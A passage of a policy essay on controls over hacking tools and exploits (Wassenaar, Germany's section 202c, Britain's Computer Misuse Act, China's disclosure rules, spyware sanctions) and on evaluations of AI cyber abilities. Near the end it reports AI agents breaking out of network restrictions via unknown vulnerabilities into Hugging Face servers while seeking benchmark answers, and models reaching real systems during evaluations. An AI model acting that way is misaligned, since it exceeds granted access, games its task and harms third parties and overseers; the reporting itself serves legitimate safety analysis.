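Much of the burden would have fallen on conversations inside the United States. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign, so explaining an unpublished technique to them could have been a deemed export. His group could not always avoid this by publishing. For example, it had to sign a confidentiality agreement to study the security of devices on the electricity grid. Trainers who taught paid courses at security conferences seldom publish their materials, so they would have had the same difficulty with foreign students.

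Four members of Congress wrote in a letter, quoted by SecurityWeek, that researchers often report flaws to a company's general email address for such reports without knowing who will read the message. If a foreign employee read it, the researcher might have unknowingly exported controlled technology. Harley Geiger of the testing company Rapid7 said that a multinational might need a licence to send penetration-testing software to its own subsidiary.

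Dullien worried more about the power the rules gave governments than about paperwork. He imagined a researcher, Bob, who has been reporting browser flaws to a foreign company. Bob's own intelligence service tells him he has been breaking export law, but it can easily get him permission in future if he lets the service use each exploit for three months first. This pressure can work without anyone prosecuting Bob. Dullien expected vague rules to push researchers towards selling exploits to their own governments or working for defence contractors.

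Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, defined as software designed to send data out of a computer or network without informed permission from its creator or the user. Spyware must do this to be useful, and most security tools do not. An advantage of this definition was that it included consent, but consent is hard to determine from a program's code. For example, a penetration-testing tool that copies files with the owner's permission can also copy them without it.

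Supporters of the controls thought the critics exaggerated. Privacy International argued that a product was not controlled just because it could help an intruder, since the entries covered only products "specially designed" for the purpose. It expected officials to interpret the entries sensibly, if only because customs officers do not want pointless work. Access Now, a digital rights group, compared the wording with technical documents for existing surveillance products and found both of the 2013 controls narrowly tailored. The sandbox is a good reason to doubt this, because it is a defensive tool specially designed for use with malware. Privacy International itself noted that most countries had no definition of "specially designed" and that exporters found the term confusing.

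### Renegotiation

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, said the United States would try to remove the intrusion-software controls at that year's Wassenaar meetings. Any change needed the agreement of all 41 members, and in December the American delegation got only minor changes to the wording. It tried again the next year, with two outside experts advising on vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and had much more success.

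The bureau lists three changes that resulted. The phrase "command and control" replaced broader wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software. This appears to take sandboxes out of the controls, because analysts use them to watch malware, not to direct attacks. A new note exempted software limited to installing updates with the owner's permission. Another exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The bureau and Hinck both date all three changes to December 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records only the new notes, so "command and control" was probably one of the minor changes made in 2016.

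The new definition of vulnerability disclosure is finding, reporting or analysing a flaw with those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. The researcher with the covering letter could now send it to the vendor without a licence. Two researchers comparing ways around ASLR could not be sure the exemption covered them, because neither was responsible for fixing anything. The exemption also applied only to technology, so penetration-testing products stayed on the list.

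The United States did not adopt the revised controls until the bureau issued an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. According to the law firm alert *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), the department wanted to make sure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices". The rule came with a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send these products to most countries without applying. The main limits are:

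- ACE does not cover exports to a small group of embargoed countries or, with narrow exceptions, to governments in a longer list of restricted countries.
- In a subset of those countries, which includes China and Russia, it does not cover most private customers either. Banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries are exempt from this limit, as are vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
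- Nobody can use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

The last condition separates the spyware console from the testing tool, which the 2013 definition could not do. Police use spyware on people who have not agreed to it, so a company that sells it to police will normally need a licence, whatever country those police are in. A testing company whose customers have permission usually won't need one. ACE also covers most deemed exports, which would have resolved much of Bratus's difficulty with foreign students.

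| | Wassenaar text, 2013 | US proposal, 2015 | US rules since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware console for police | Licence | Licence, with refusal likely if it supports zero-day exploits | Licence in almost every case |
| Commercial penetration-testing tool | Licence, unless mass-market | Licence, except for Canada | No licence for most countries; licence for restricted governments and many private customers in China and Russia |
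| Explaining a reliable exploit privately to a foreign vendor | Licence possible | Licence, except for Canada | No licence |

### What the revised rule costs

The interim rule received only 12 comments. Several commenters found it complicated, and one company warned that it would have to check whether foreign researchers had links to a restricted government before discussing flaws with them. The bureau agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but refused to drop the requirement, because it did not want those governments to get controlled tools through someone acting for them.

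In the final rule (Federal Register, 2022), the bureau estimated that the new controls would add 170 licence applications a year. At 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour, the total cost came to $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied a better figure.

The commenter was probably right. The $2,520 covers the time spent filling in forms but leaves out the cost of working out whether a product is on the list, checking who the customers are, waiting for an answer and losing a sale in the meantime. The bureau also had no export records for the new intrusion-software entries, so it estimated the number of shipments and assumed that 0.03% of them, about 50, would need a licence. It based the other 120 applications on past exports under older entries that the rule also changed. Still, if the rule had been nearly as disruptive as the 2015 proposal, more than a dozen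 people would probably have written in.

### Did the predicted harm happen?

The 2015 proposal never took effect, so nearly all of its critics' claims about it were forecasts. But the Wassenaar text took effect elsewhere, including in the EU, whose control list covered intrusion software from 2015. Katie Moussouris, one of the two experts who advised the American delegation, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that every member except the United States had adopted the controls by December 2017. If the text was as harmful as its critics thought, it should have affected researchers in those countries.

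One clear case was Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into phones and hand over their methods so that the manufacturers can fix the flaws. HP, which ran it, withdrew from the 2015 contest in Tokyo because it was difficult to get export licences in time. Contestants from different countries had to explain unpublished exploits to an American company, which is the kind of exchange that 4.E.1.c covered. The contest returned to Tokyo in 2016, before the exemption for vulnerability disclosure existed, but by then the Japanese company Trend Micro had bought the business that organised it. The missed year delayed reports of some flaws, though nobody knows how many, and the researchers could have reported them in other ways.

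Other evidence is weaker. Moussouris argued that export paperwork could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world in May 2017, by days or weeks. The controls applied in Europe at the time, without the later exemption for incident response, but she gave no example of a European defender who had waited for a licence. In a SecurityWeek article on the failed talks of 2016, Erka Koivunen of the Finnish security company F-Secure said that rules of this type might stop researchers from collaborating or publishing. He added, about two years after the EU controls took effect, that it was not yet clear whether this fear was unfounded.

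European researchers may have had an easier time than the American forecasts implied because the EU's version was milder. It kept the mass-market exemption, and most dual-use products can move between EU countries without a licence. A researcher in Germany could therefore work with a colleague in France more freely than Bratus could have worked with some of his own students under the American proposal. Officials may also have interpreted the entries as generously as Privacy International expected, or researchers may have ignored the controls.

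The lack of reported cases does not prove that the controls were harmless. A researcher who decides not to share an exploit leaves no record, and Dullien argued that governments could put pressure on people without taking them to court. If he was right, the harm is hard to test for, because a harmless rule and an intimidating one would both produce few prosecutions. The Tokyo contest shows that the Wassenaar text could disrupt defensive work, but there is much less evidence that it did so often.

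### Did the controls hinder spyware companies?

Spyware companies should be easier to control than most suppliers of attack tools. They know who their customers are, because they negotiate contracts with governments and then train and support the users. A licensing officer can therefore ask who the buyer is before the sale. A government that cannot write good spyware itself may have few alternatives, so refusing a licence could make a real difference to what it can do.

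After the EU controls took effect, Italy gave Hacking Team a global licence, which covered sales to many countries without a separate decision on each one. In July 2015 an intruder published the company's internal files, which showed that its customers had included the governments of Sudan and Ethiopia. Some of the sales to them were made before the controls took effect. Italy revoked the global licence in the spring of 2016. The company then had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU, but it remained in business.

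The controls let Italy block particular sales, but for about a year it chose not to review them one by one. It became stricter only after the leak publicly embarrassed the company. The licence requirement was of some use, because without it Italy would have had less to revoke. The case does not show how many sales the controls prevented, or whether the customers who lost access bought something similar elsewhere.

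In joint recommendations that New America published, rights groups had warned in advance that non-compliance would be a major issue, and had asked governments to check on customers both before and after a sale. They also wanted more public data on licensing and enforcement. In a March briefing, Maurer (2016) described growing evidence that North American and European companies were selling to countries that used the technology to violate human rights, but noted that new markets like this one still lacked comprehensive data. Without figures for license applications and refusals, there is no good way to compare sales before and after 2015.

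Reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the EU controls began, and the EU started to rewrite its export law with more emphasis on human rights. Israel has never joined Wassenaar, but its law automatically adopts the Wassenaar control lists. In early 2016 Israel tried to define intrusion software more rigorously, but a few months later it substantially reduced its licence requirements instead. Governments that wanted to restrict particular spyware firms later turned to end-user controls.

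## Did limits on selling and sharing exploits stop attackers or defenders?

Export licences apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. Governments have also tried to control exploits by making it a crime to produce or share them, controlling who hears about an unpatched vulnerability, and penalising particular companies that sell exploits.

| Rule | What it restricts | Who has to obey it |
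|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 202c (2007) | Programs whose purpose is illegal access to data | Everyone in the country |
| Britain, section 3A (in force 2008) | Tools made or supplied for computer crime | Everyone in the country |
| China, vulnerability rules (2021) | Information about unpatched flaws | Product makers and researchers |
| United States, Entity List entries (2021) | Supplying four named companies | Anyone exporting goods, software or know-how covered by American export law |
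| United States, spyware order (2023) | Government use of risky commercial spyware | Federal agencies |

The bans on tools alarmed many defenders who faced little risk of prosecution. The rules aimed at named companies interfered least with ordinary security work, but those companies have found several ways around them.

### Germany's hacker paragraph

Section 202c of the German criminal code took effect in August 2007. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from Germany's informatics society (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), explains how it builds on the two sections before it. Section 202a makes it a crime to get around a security measure and access data without authority, and 202b makes it a crime to intercept data without authority. Section 202c punishes people who prepare either crime, for instance by making or distributing computer programs "whose purpose is the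 commission of such an act".

It was unclear whether a program's purpose under section 202c meant what its author wanted, what most users did with it, or whatever it was technically good for. On the last reading, the hospital engineer's test for unpatched servers would have been illegal. Section 202c implemented the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which expressly exempts authorised testing or protection of a computer system from its ban on tools, but the German legislature did not copy that exemption.

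Researchers reacted before any court had ruled on the law. SecurityFocus' *German anti-hacker law* (2007) reports that Stefan Esser removed all the exploit code from the Month of PHP Bugs, his website about flaws in a popular web programming language. Make's *The Hacker Tool Law in Effect* reports that KisMAC, a program for detecting wireless networks, shut down on the day the law took effect, as did the hacker group Phenoelit. HD Moore, the creator of Metasploit, said he was "staying out of Germany" because nearly everything his project published could fall under the law. A reader posted Moore's remarks beneath Schneier's *New German Hacking Law* (2007).

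The government's own Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had promoted John the Ripper, a program that guesses passwords and lets administrators find weak ones. Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), a law firm's note from that September, reports that the magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against the agency for doing so. The Register (2009) instead reports that TecChannel was under investigation and the BSI found no criminal intent. The law firm is more likely to be right because it was writing within days of the news, and a discussion that month on Openwall's mailing list (2007), run by the makers of John the Ripper, also describes the agency as the target. Either way, prosecutors did not bring charges.

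The security company n.runs then tested what the law meant by putting BTCrack, its tool for cracking Bluetooth connections, back online on 25 September with previously unreleased source code. Zoller (2007) wrote in the announcement, *n.runs AG puts §202 law to the test*, that many German companies and researchers had withdrawn their tools for fear of litigation. Nearly two years later, Rasch (2009) could find no prosecutions under section 202c, as he reported in *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one*. He also wrote that many security companies had announced they were leaving Germany, but he did not count how many left.

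### What the Constitutional Court decided

People who worked with such tools challenged section 202c in the Federal Constitutional Court. In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court dismissed the challenge because the complainants were not really at risk of prosecution, but its reasons gave researchers most of what they wanted. Slides by the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, *Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB*, quote the central passage, under which a program must do more than be suitable for a crime. Someone must have developed or modified it intending to use it for illegal access or interception, and there must be some outward sign of that intention.

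Under this test the hospital engineer's program is legal. If a thief changes one line so that it copies patient records, only the changed version is covered. Malware that a criminal wrote is covered from the start, but an analyst who obtains a sample to check the hospital's defences commits no crime, because the analyst does not intend to prepare one.

The court therefore removed most of the legal risk within two years. Much of the early damage occurred because people followed the broadest reading of a vague text. The government could have prevented that damage by copying the convention's exemption.

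There is little sign that the law hindered attackers. Rasch judged that it had not reduced the spread of hacking tools in Germany or anywhere else, and Petersen and colleagues write that criminals still use them, though neither source measured this. The law probably had little effect, because a German criminal could download the same tools from a foreign website, and someone already willing to break into computers was unlikely to worry about a lesser offence of preparing to do so.

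### Why German researchers still want reform

Seventeen years after the judgment, researchers still complain about the "hacker paragraphs", but section 202a has caused most of the recent trouble. In the best-known case, German courts convicted a programmer who found a serious flaw in e-commerce software from a company called Modern Solution and checked it himself. Petersen and colleagues attribute the conviction to 202c in one passage, but heise's *CCC*, an article on the later reform debate, says it was under 202a. Elsewhere in their paper, Petersen and colleagues discuss a ruling from the same case on a question about 202a, in which the regional court in Aachen held that a password counted as "special" protection although it was stored unencrypted.

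Someone who reports a flaw may have to admit to a crime, because section 202a applies regardless of motive and can apply even if the person never looks at the data. Petersen and colleagues say that volunteers therefore often report flaws through the BSI or the Chaos Computer Club, which receive more reports than they can easily handle. Companies seldom answer researchers who ask for permission first. The white paper cites an independent researcher in the EU who got replies from 15% of the companies he approached, some after months, and only about 13% allowed testing without restrictive conditions.

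In 2024 the federal justice ministry proposed a draft law, BMJ (2024), to separate legitimate security research from criminal conduct and to raise the penalties for serious attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure. The ministry deliberately left 202c unchanged. heise's *The new cybercriminal law* explains that 202c punishes only preparation for a crime, so a new exemption in 202a would also protect someone who prepares for exempt research. heise thought this was probably correct in law but reasonably wanted the text to say so, since misunderstandings about 202c were already circulating.

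The government fell before the draft went any further. The present coalition has promised legal certainty for security research, but Rudl (2026), in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, found that in late August this was still only a vague statement of intent. Petersen and colleagues want 202a to require prosecutors to prove intent to cause harm, and they want parliament to amend or abolish 202c. They consider Poland's law the most liberal in Europe because it exempts people who act solely to secure a system. The exemption is in the same article that bans hacking tools, so toolmakers do not have to infer it from another section.

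### Britain's ban on supplying tools

Under Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to make or supply a tool intending it to be used for a computer crime, to supply one believing that it is likely to be used that way, or to obtain one for such a purpose. The word "likely" causes the most difficulty, because anyone who publishes a good exploit for a common flaw knows that some of the people who download it will be criminals. To limit this problem, guidance directs prosecutors to consider whether the tool was developed solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and how widely people use it lawfully.

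Prosecutors have used the section against people who supplied criminals. In 2018 a court jailed Goncalo Esteves for two years. He had sold software that disguised malware from antivirus programs and run a website, reFUD.me, where customers could pay to check whether those programs would detect their malware. Adam Mudd also admitted an offence under the section. As a teenager he had built a service that customers used for about 1.7 million attacks on websites and other targets. In both cases attackers paid for a service that depended on its owner, so shutting it down hindered them, at least until they found a replacement. A ban on tools can therefore hinder attackers if prosecutors can find the seller and show what the seller intended.

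British researchers, like German ones, complain mainly about the law on unauthorised access. The Computer Misuse Act has no general defence for good-faith research. An earlier proposal, printed in CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp reacts to new amendment tabled to Data (Use and Access) Bill*, would have protected people whose actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime or were justified in the public interest. It would have amended sections 1 and 3, which cover access and damage, and did not mention section 3A.

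The government announced its own reform in May 2026, as part of a National Security Bill. Sources briefed on the plan described a much narrower defence to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*:

- It would cover only scanning systems that are connected to the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.
- Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the industry.
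- They would have to do the tests themselves, so they could not give the work to junior colleagues. The plan did not address AI tools that test software on their own.

The hospital engineer does not need this defence, because she has permission to test her employer's servers. An outsider who scanned the hospital from the internet and saw signs of the unpatched software would have to stop there. He could not send the long file name that would show whether the flaw was real, although system owners routinely want that proof before they act. The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal, and CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* shows that the government still plans to use a forthcoming National Security Bill.

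British companies complain that competitors in Germany have an easier time. The Germans say the same about Poland, Portugal and Belgium.

### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies issued rules to control information about security flaws before they are fixed. The rules took effect that September. A company that makes software or network equipment must report a vulnerability in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report must include the affected versions, the flaw's technical characteristics and how much harm it could do. Few companies can write and distribute a patch in two days, so the ministry accumulates descriptions of unpatched flaws.

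Researchers are encouraged to report flaws to the ministry but do not have to. They generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they may not publish programs designed to exploit flaws and endanger networks. They also may not give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai can tell Apple about a flaw in the iPhone but, before the flaw is public, cannot discuss it with a colleague in Berlin or send it to a foreign body that coordinates fixes across several companies.

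Some of this helps defenders. Criminals learn less if nobody publishes a flaw before there is a patch, and a government that hears early can warn hospitals and power stations. Petersen and colleagues note that, since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to national authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the urgent European reports concern flaws that attackers are already exploiting, whereas the Chinese rule also covers flaws that no attacker knows about, which are the most valuable to an intelligence service.

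*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces where the Chinese reports go. They found that the ministry shares them with the national emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Two other partners, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Beijing Topsec, have links to past military hacking. Cary and Del Rosso also described a separate, voluntary arrangement in which 151 security companies supply the Ministry of State Security with at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical.

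This is good evidence that people who attack foreign networks can see the reports, but it doesn't show any particular flaw passing from a report to an attack. Microsoft suggested in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rules probably explained why groups based in China had been using more zero-day exploits. The timing fits, but those groups were already good at finding unknown flaws. Early in 2021, months before the rules existed, one of them used several to break into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world.

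The effect on Chinese researchers is also hard to measure. Software companies usually thank people who report flaws, so one could compare the number of Chinese names before and after 2021. But researchers can ask to remain anonymous, and a fall in the count could have other causes. From 2018, for example, the government kept Chinese teams away from foreign hacking contests, which they had often won, and in 2020 the United States put the security company Qihoo 360, which had found many flaws, on its Entity List.

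One case suggests that researchers face pressure beyond what the rules require. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free component in a vast number of programs. The flaw was among the most serious ever found. The rules allowed the engineer to tell Apache because it maintains Log4j. Alibaba was not the maker, so it had no duty to report within two days. The ministry still suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Other Chinese companies could easily conclude that they should tell the government first.

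### Naming the sellers

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put four companies on the Entity List. It said that NSO Group and Candiru, both Israeli, had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists, officials and others, and that Positive Technologies of Russia and a Singaporean firm known as COSEINC had trafficked in tools for breaking into computers. Since then, anyone who wants to send these companies American goods, software or technology has needed a licence, which the department normally refuses. Without one, an American researcher could no longer sell NSO an exploit and NSO could no longer order American servers, but it could still sell its spyware to foreign police forces.

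The listing still hurt NSO. Within weeks the credit rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on about $500 million of debt, and in 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris gave up an attempt to buy its technology after the White House objected. Few defenders had any reason to deal with NSO, so the listing did them almost no harm. Restricting Positive Technologies did more harm to defenders, because it also sold security products and had often reported flaws to Western manufacturers. The Treasury had already imposed sanctions on it in April 2021 for working with Russian intelligence. Microsoft then removed it from a programme that gives security companies early notice of vulnerabilities, which left its honest customers worse off.

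The EU tried to control how buyers use surveillance technology through Regulation 2021/821, which has applied since September 2021. The regulation kept the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software and added a power to require export licences for unlisted surveillance products. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that a buyer may use such a product for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk must report it. The power covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people, which leaves out most penetration-testing tools.

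Export licensing works only if the licensing authority is willing to refuse licences. In November 2021 Greece granted export licences to Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, and the Greek government later confirmed to the *New York Times* that one of the licences allowed a sale to Madagascar.

President Biden's executive order of March 2023 restricted the United States government as a customer for commercial spyware. It bars federal agencies from operational use of spyware that poses a significant security risk to the government or a significant risk of abuse by foreign governments. The order allows agencies to use spyware for testing, research and developing countermeasures, so defenders kept their access and the drafters did not have to find a technical difference between defenders' tools and attackers' tools.

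The order leaves a lot to officials' judgment. In September 2024 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, another Israeli spyware company. Officials soon suspended the contract to check that it complied with the order. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. Officials lifted the suspension that August.

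Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to try to get more countries to adopt limits of this kind, and more than twenty states backed its voluntary code of practice in April 2025. The code asks governments to supervise their own use of commercial hacking tools, control exports and penalise irresponsible sellers, while acknowledging that such tools have legitimate uses. Israel, where NSO and Candiru are based, did not sign the declaration that launched the process.

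### How the sellers get around it

A rule about named companies is easier to avoid than one about a technology, because a company can change its name. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Candiru had registered under five different names between 2014 and 2020, before the United States listed it. The Commerce Department included the old names in its entry, but it can only list the names it knows about.

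Companies can also avoid the restrictions by relocating or adding subsidiaries. When the department listed Intellexa and its partner Cytrox in 2023, it had to name companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. For most of the list's history, an entry did not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. The department extended the restrictions in September 2025 to any company at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change for a year that November.

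The Treasury imposed stronger sanctions on Intellexa's founder and several of its companies in March 2024. The security company Recorded Future saw less Predator activity afterwards, but within months it found new servers that were harder to trace. The sanctions probably raised Intellexa's costs and drove away some customers without putting it out of business.

In *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), the Atlantic Council mapped 435 companies and people connected with the spyware market in 42 countries. It found that vendors often changed their names, moved between jurisdictions and raised money across borders. Resellers make sales harder to trace, since a government that buys through a local middleman may never appear in the manufacturer's records. NSO adapted differently, confirming in October 2025 that a group of American investors had bought it.

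Exploit brokers are even harder to regulate. They buy exploits from whoever finds them and resell them, usually in secret. In 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for exploits that could take over iPhones and Android phones, and said it would sell them only to a country outside NATO. One of its suppliers was Peter Williams, an Australian who ran Trenchant, the part of L3Harris that develops exploits for the American government and its allies. Over three years he stole at least eight exploit components and received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency for selling them.

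Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison. The same month, the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner. Neither step restricted defenders' work, because the prosecution was for theft and the sanctions applied to one customer. Although Trenchant had sold only to approved governments, its exploits still reached a Russian broker through Williams, who was in charge of it.

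## What do evaluations of AI cyber abilities measure, and what do they leave out?

Officials considering a rule about an AI model can consult many test results, unlike those who restricted encryption, spyware and exploits. But few of these results measure uplift. Most show what a model can do by itself in a laboratory, not how often attackers would use it or who would try to stop them.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts evaluation methods into automated tests, expert red-teaming (specialists probing a model by hand for dangerous abilities) and trials with people. Only the trials compare people who have access to the model with people who don't, and such trials are rare.

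### Tests of the model alone

In capture-the-flag tasks, which come from hacking competitions, the model has to break into a system with a deliberate weakness and read a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder reports that by May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was solving 99% of the tasks at the second-hardest level and 71.4% at the hardest. The tasks are easy to score because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. But each one tests a narrow skill, on a system that always has a weakness the model can exploit.

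AISI also uses results like these to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then performed well above even the faster trend.

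Other tests separate finding a vulnerability from building an exploit for it. In a finding test, the model reads source code and reports flaws, and someone has to check whether each one is real. In an exploit-building test, the model starts with a description of a known flaw. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It grades models on a scale of 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running arbitrary code.

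In July 2026, British and American officials used this benchmark to assess Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached the top of the ladder on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models, which their makers keep on their own servers, did so on an average of 20. This suggests that an attacker who could get only an open model was much worse off at this task, though the paper adds that the gap was narrowing.

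The most realistic automated test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack, moving from one machine to the next. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose steadily each time AISI multiplied the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. Results therefore depend partly on spending, and an evaluator who stops at a small budget will underestimate what a better-funded attacker could get from the same model.

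Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the company network in April 2026. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that in May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run through attack paths its designers had not intended, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

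AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Nobody was defending the network either. Earlier in the year, AISI had acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of that time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so a model that finishes a range might be caught early in an attack on a defended network, such as a bank's.

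But many real networks are unmonitored, and accidents have provided some evidence about those. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. In July, however, OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a benchmark and used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get past network restrictions and break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

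### A trial with people

AISI commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and some with a technical background. They gave half of the participants AI tools, which used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, arranged as three end-to-end attack chains.

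On the easiest chain, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without it. The gain for technical participants was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster.

These estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could have produced them, but that isn't evidence that AI made no difference. In a hypothetical trial with 40 novices in each group, where 30% finished without AI and 48% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. The data would be consistent with no help or with more than a doubling of the success rate. A trial of this size can detect only very large effects, particularly after the researchers divide the participants by skill.

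The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. The models' safeguards were on, and half of the people with AI had at least one request refused. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models as the public could use them in 2025, which is the right measure for judging those products but not stolen or jailbroken models.

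Newer models surpassed these results almost as soon as RAND published them in May 2026. In a June follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether, whereas the human participants had been given up to eight hours. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to deal with frozen processes.

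The follow-up had no participants, so it did not measure uplift directly. But almost no one had finished the harder chains in the original trial, and anyone able to install Claude Code could now apparently have them finished automatically. On those tasks, a novice's uplift over working without AI would have to be close to 100 points. The researchers also saw one model save time by building on another model's earlier work on the same target, so some runs may have had an easier start than the human participants did. The targets also had no active defense, which is why Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people defending the system.

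The finding that novices gain most may not hold in general. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite pattern at NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking competition with 36 challenges. Experienced teams that used AI agents gained a lot over human-only teams, while less skilled teams did worse. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 120 teams with AI and 958 without. Teams registered as one kind or the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The RAND trial assigned participants at random to prevent this. RAND's participants also mostly asked a chatbot for advice, whereas an agent that acts by itself may give more help to people who know how to direct it, at least until it no longer needs directing.

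### When is uplift "material"?

AI developers use such results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. A company usually starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack whom and by what steps. It then picks tests that stand in for the difficult steps, runs them on the new model and judges whether the results show the ability that the threshold describes. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum advises companies to update their threat models regularly, because both attackers' methods and the balance between attack and defence change.

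That judgment is often imprecise. Stelling and colleagues quote a developer whose cyber threshold is "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. The uplift must enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The company says it will measure this uplift in controlled trials, but it does not say how large a gain would be material. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 25% for how well it quantified its thresholds.

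Because thresholds of this kind include no number, a company could look at the RAND trial's 18-point gain, which was not statistically significant, and reasonably conclude either that the model had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't. The baseline is also open to argument. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model to the public, a company might decide that its own adds nothing "beyond" what people can already get, and the competitor could say the same about the next release.

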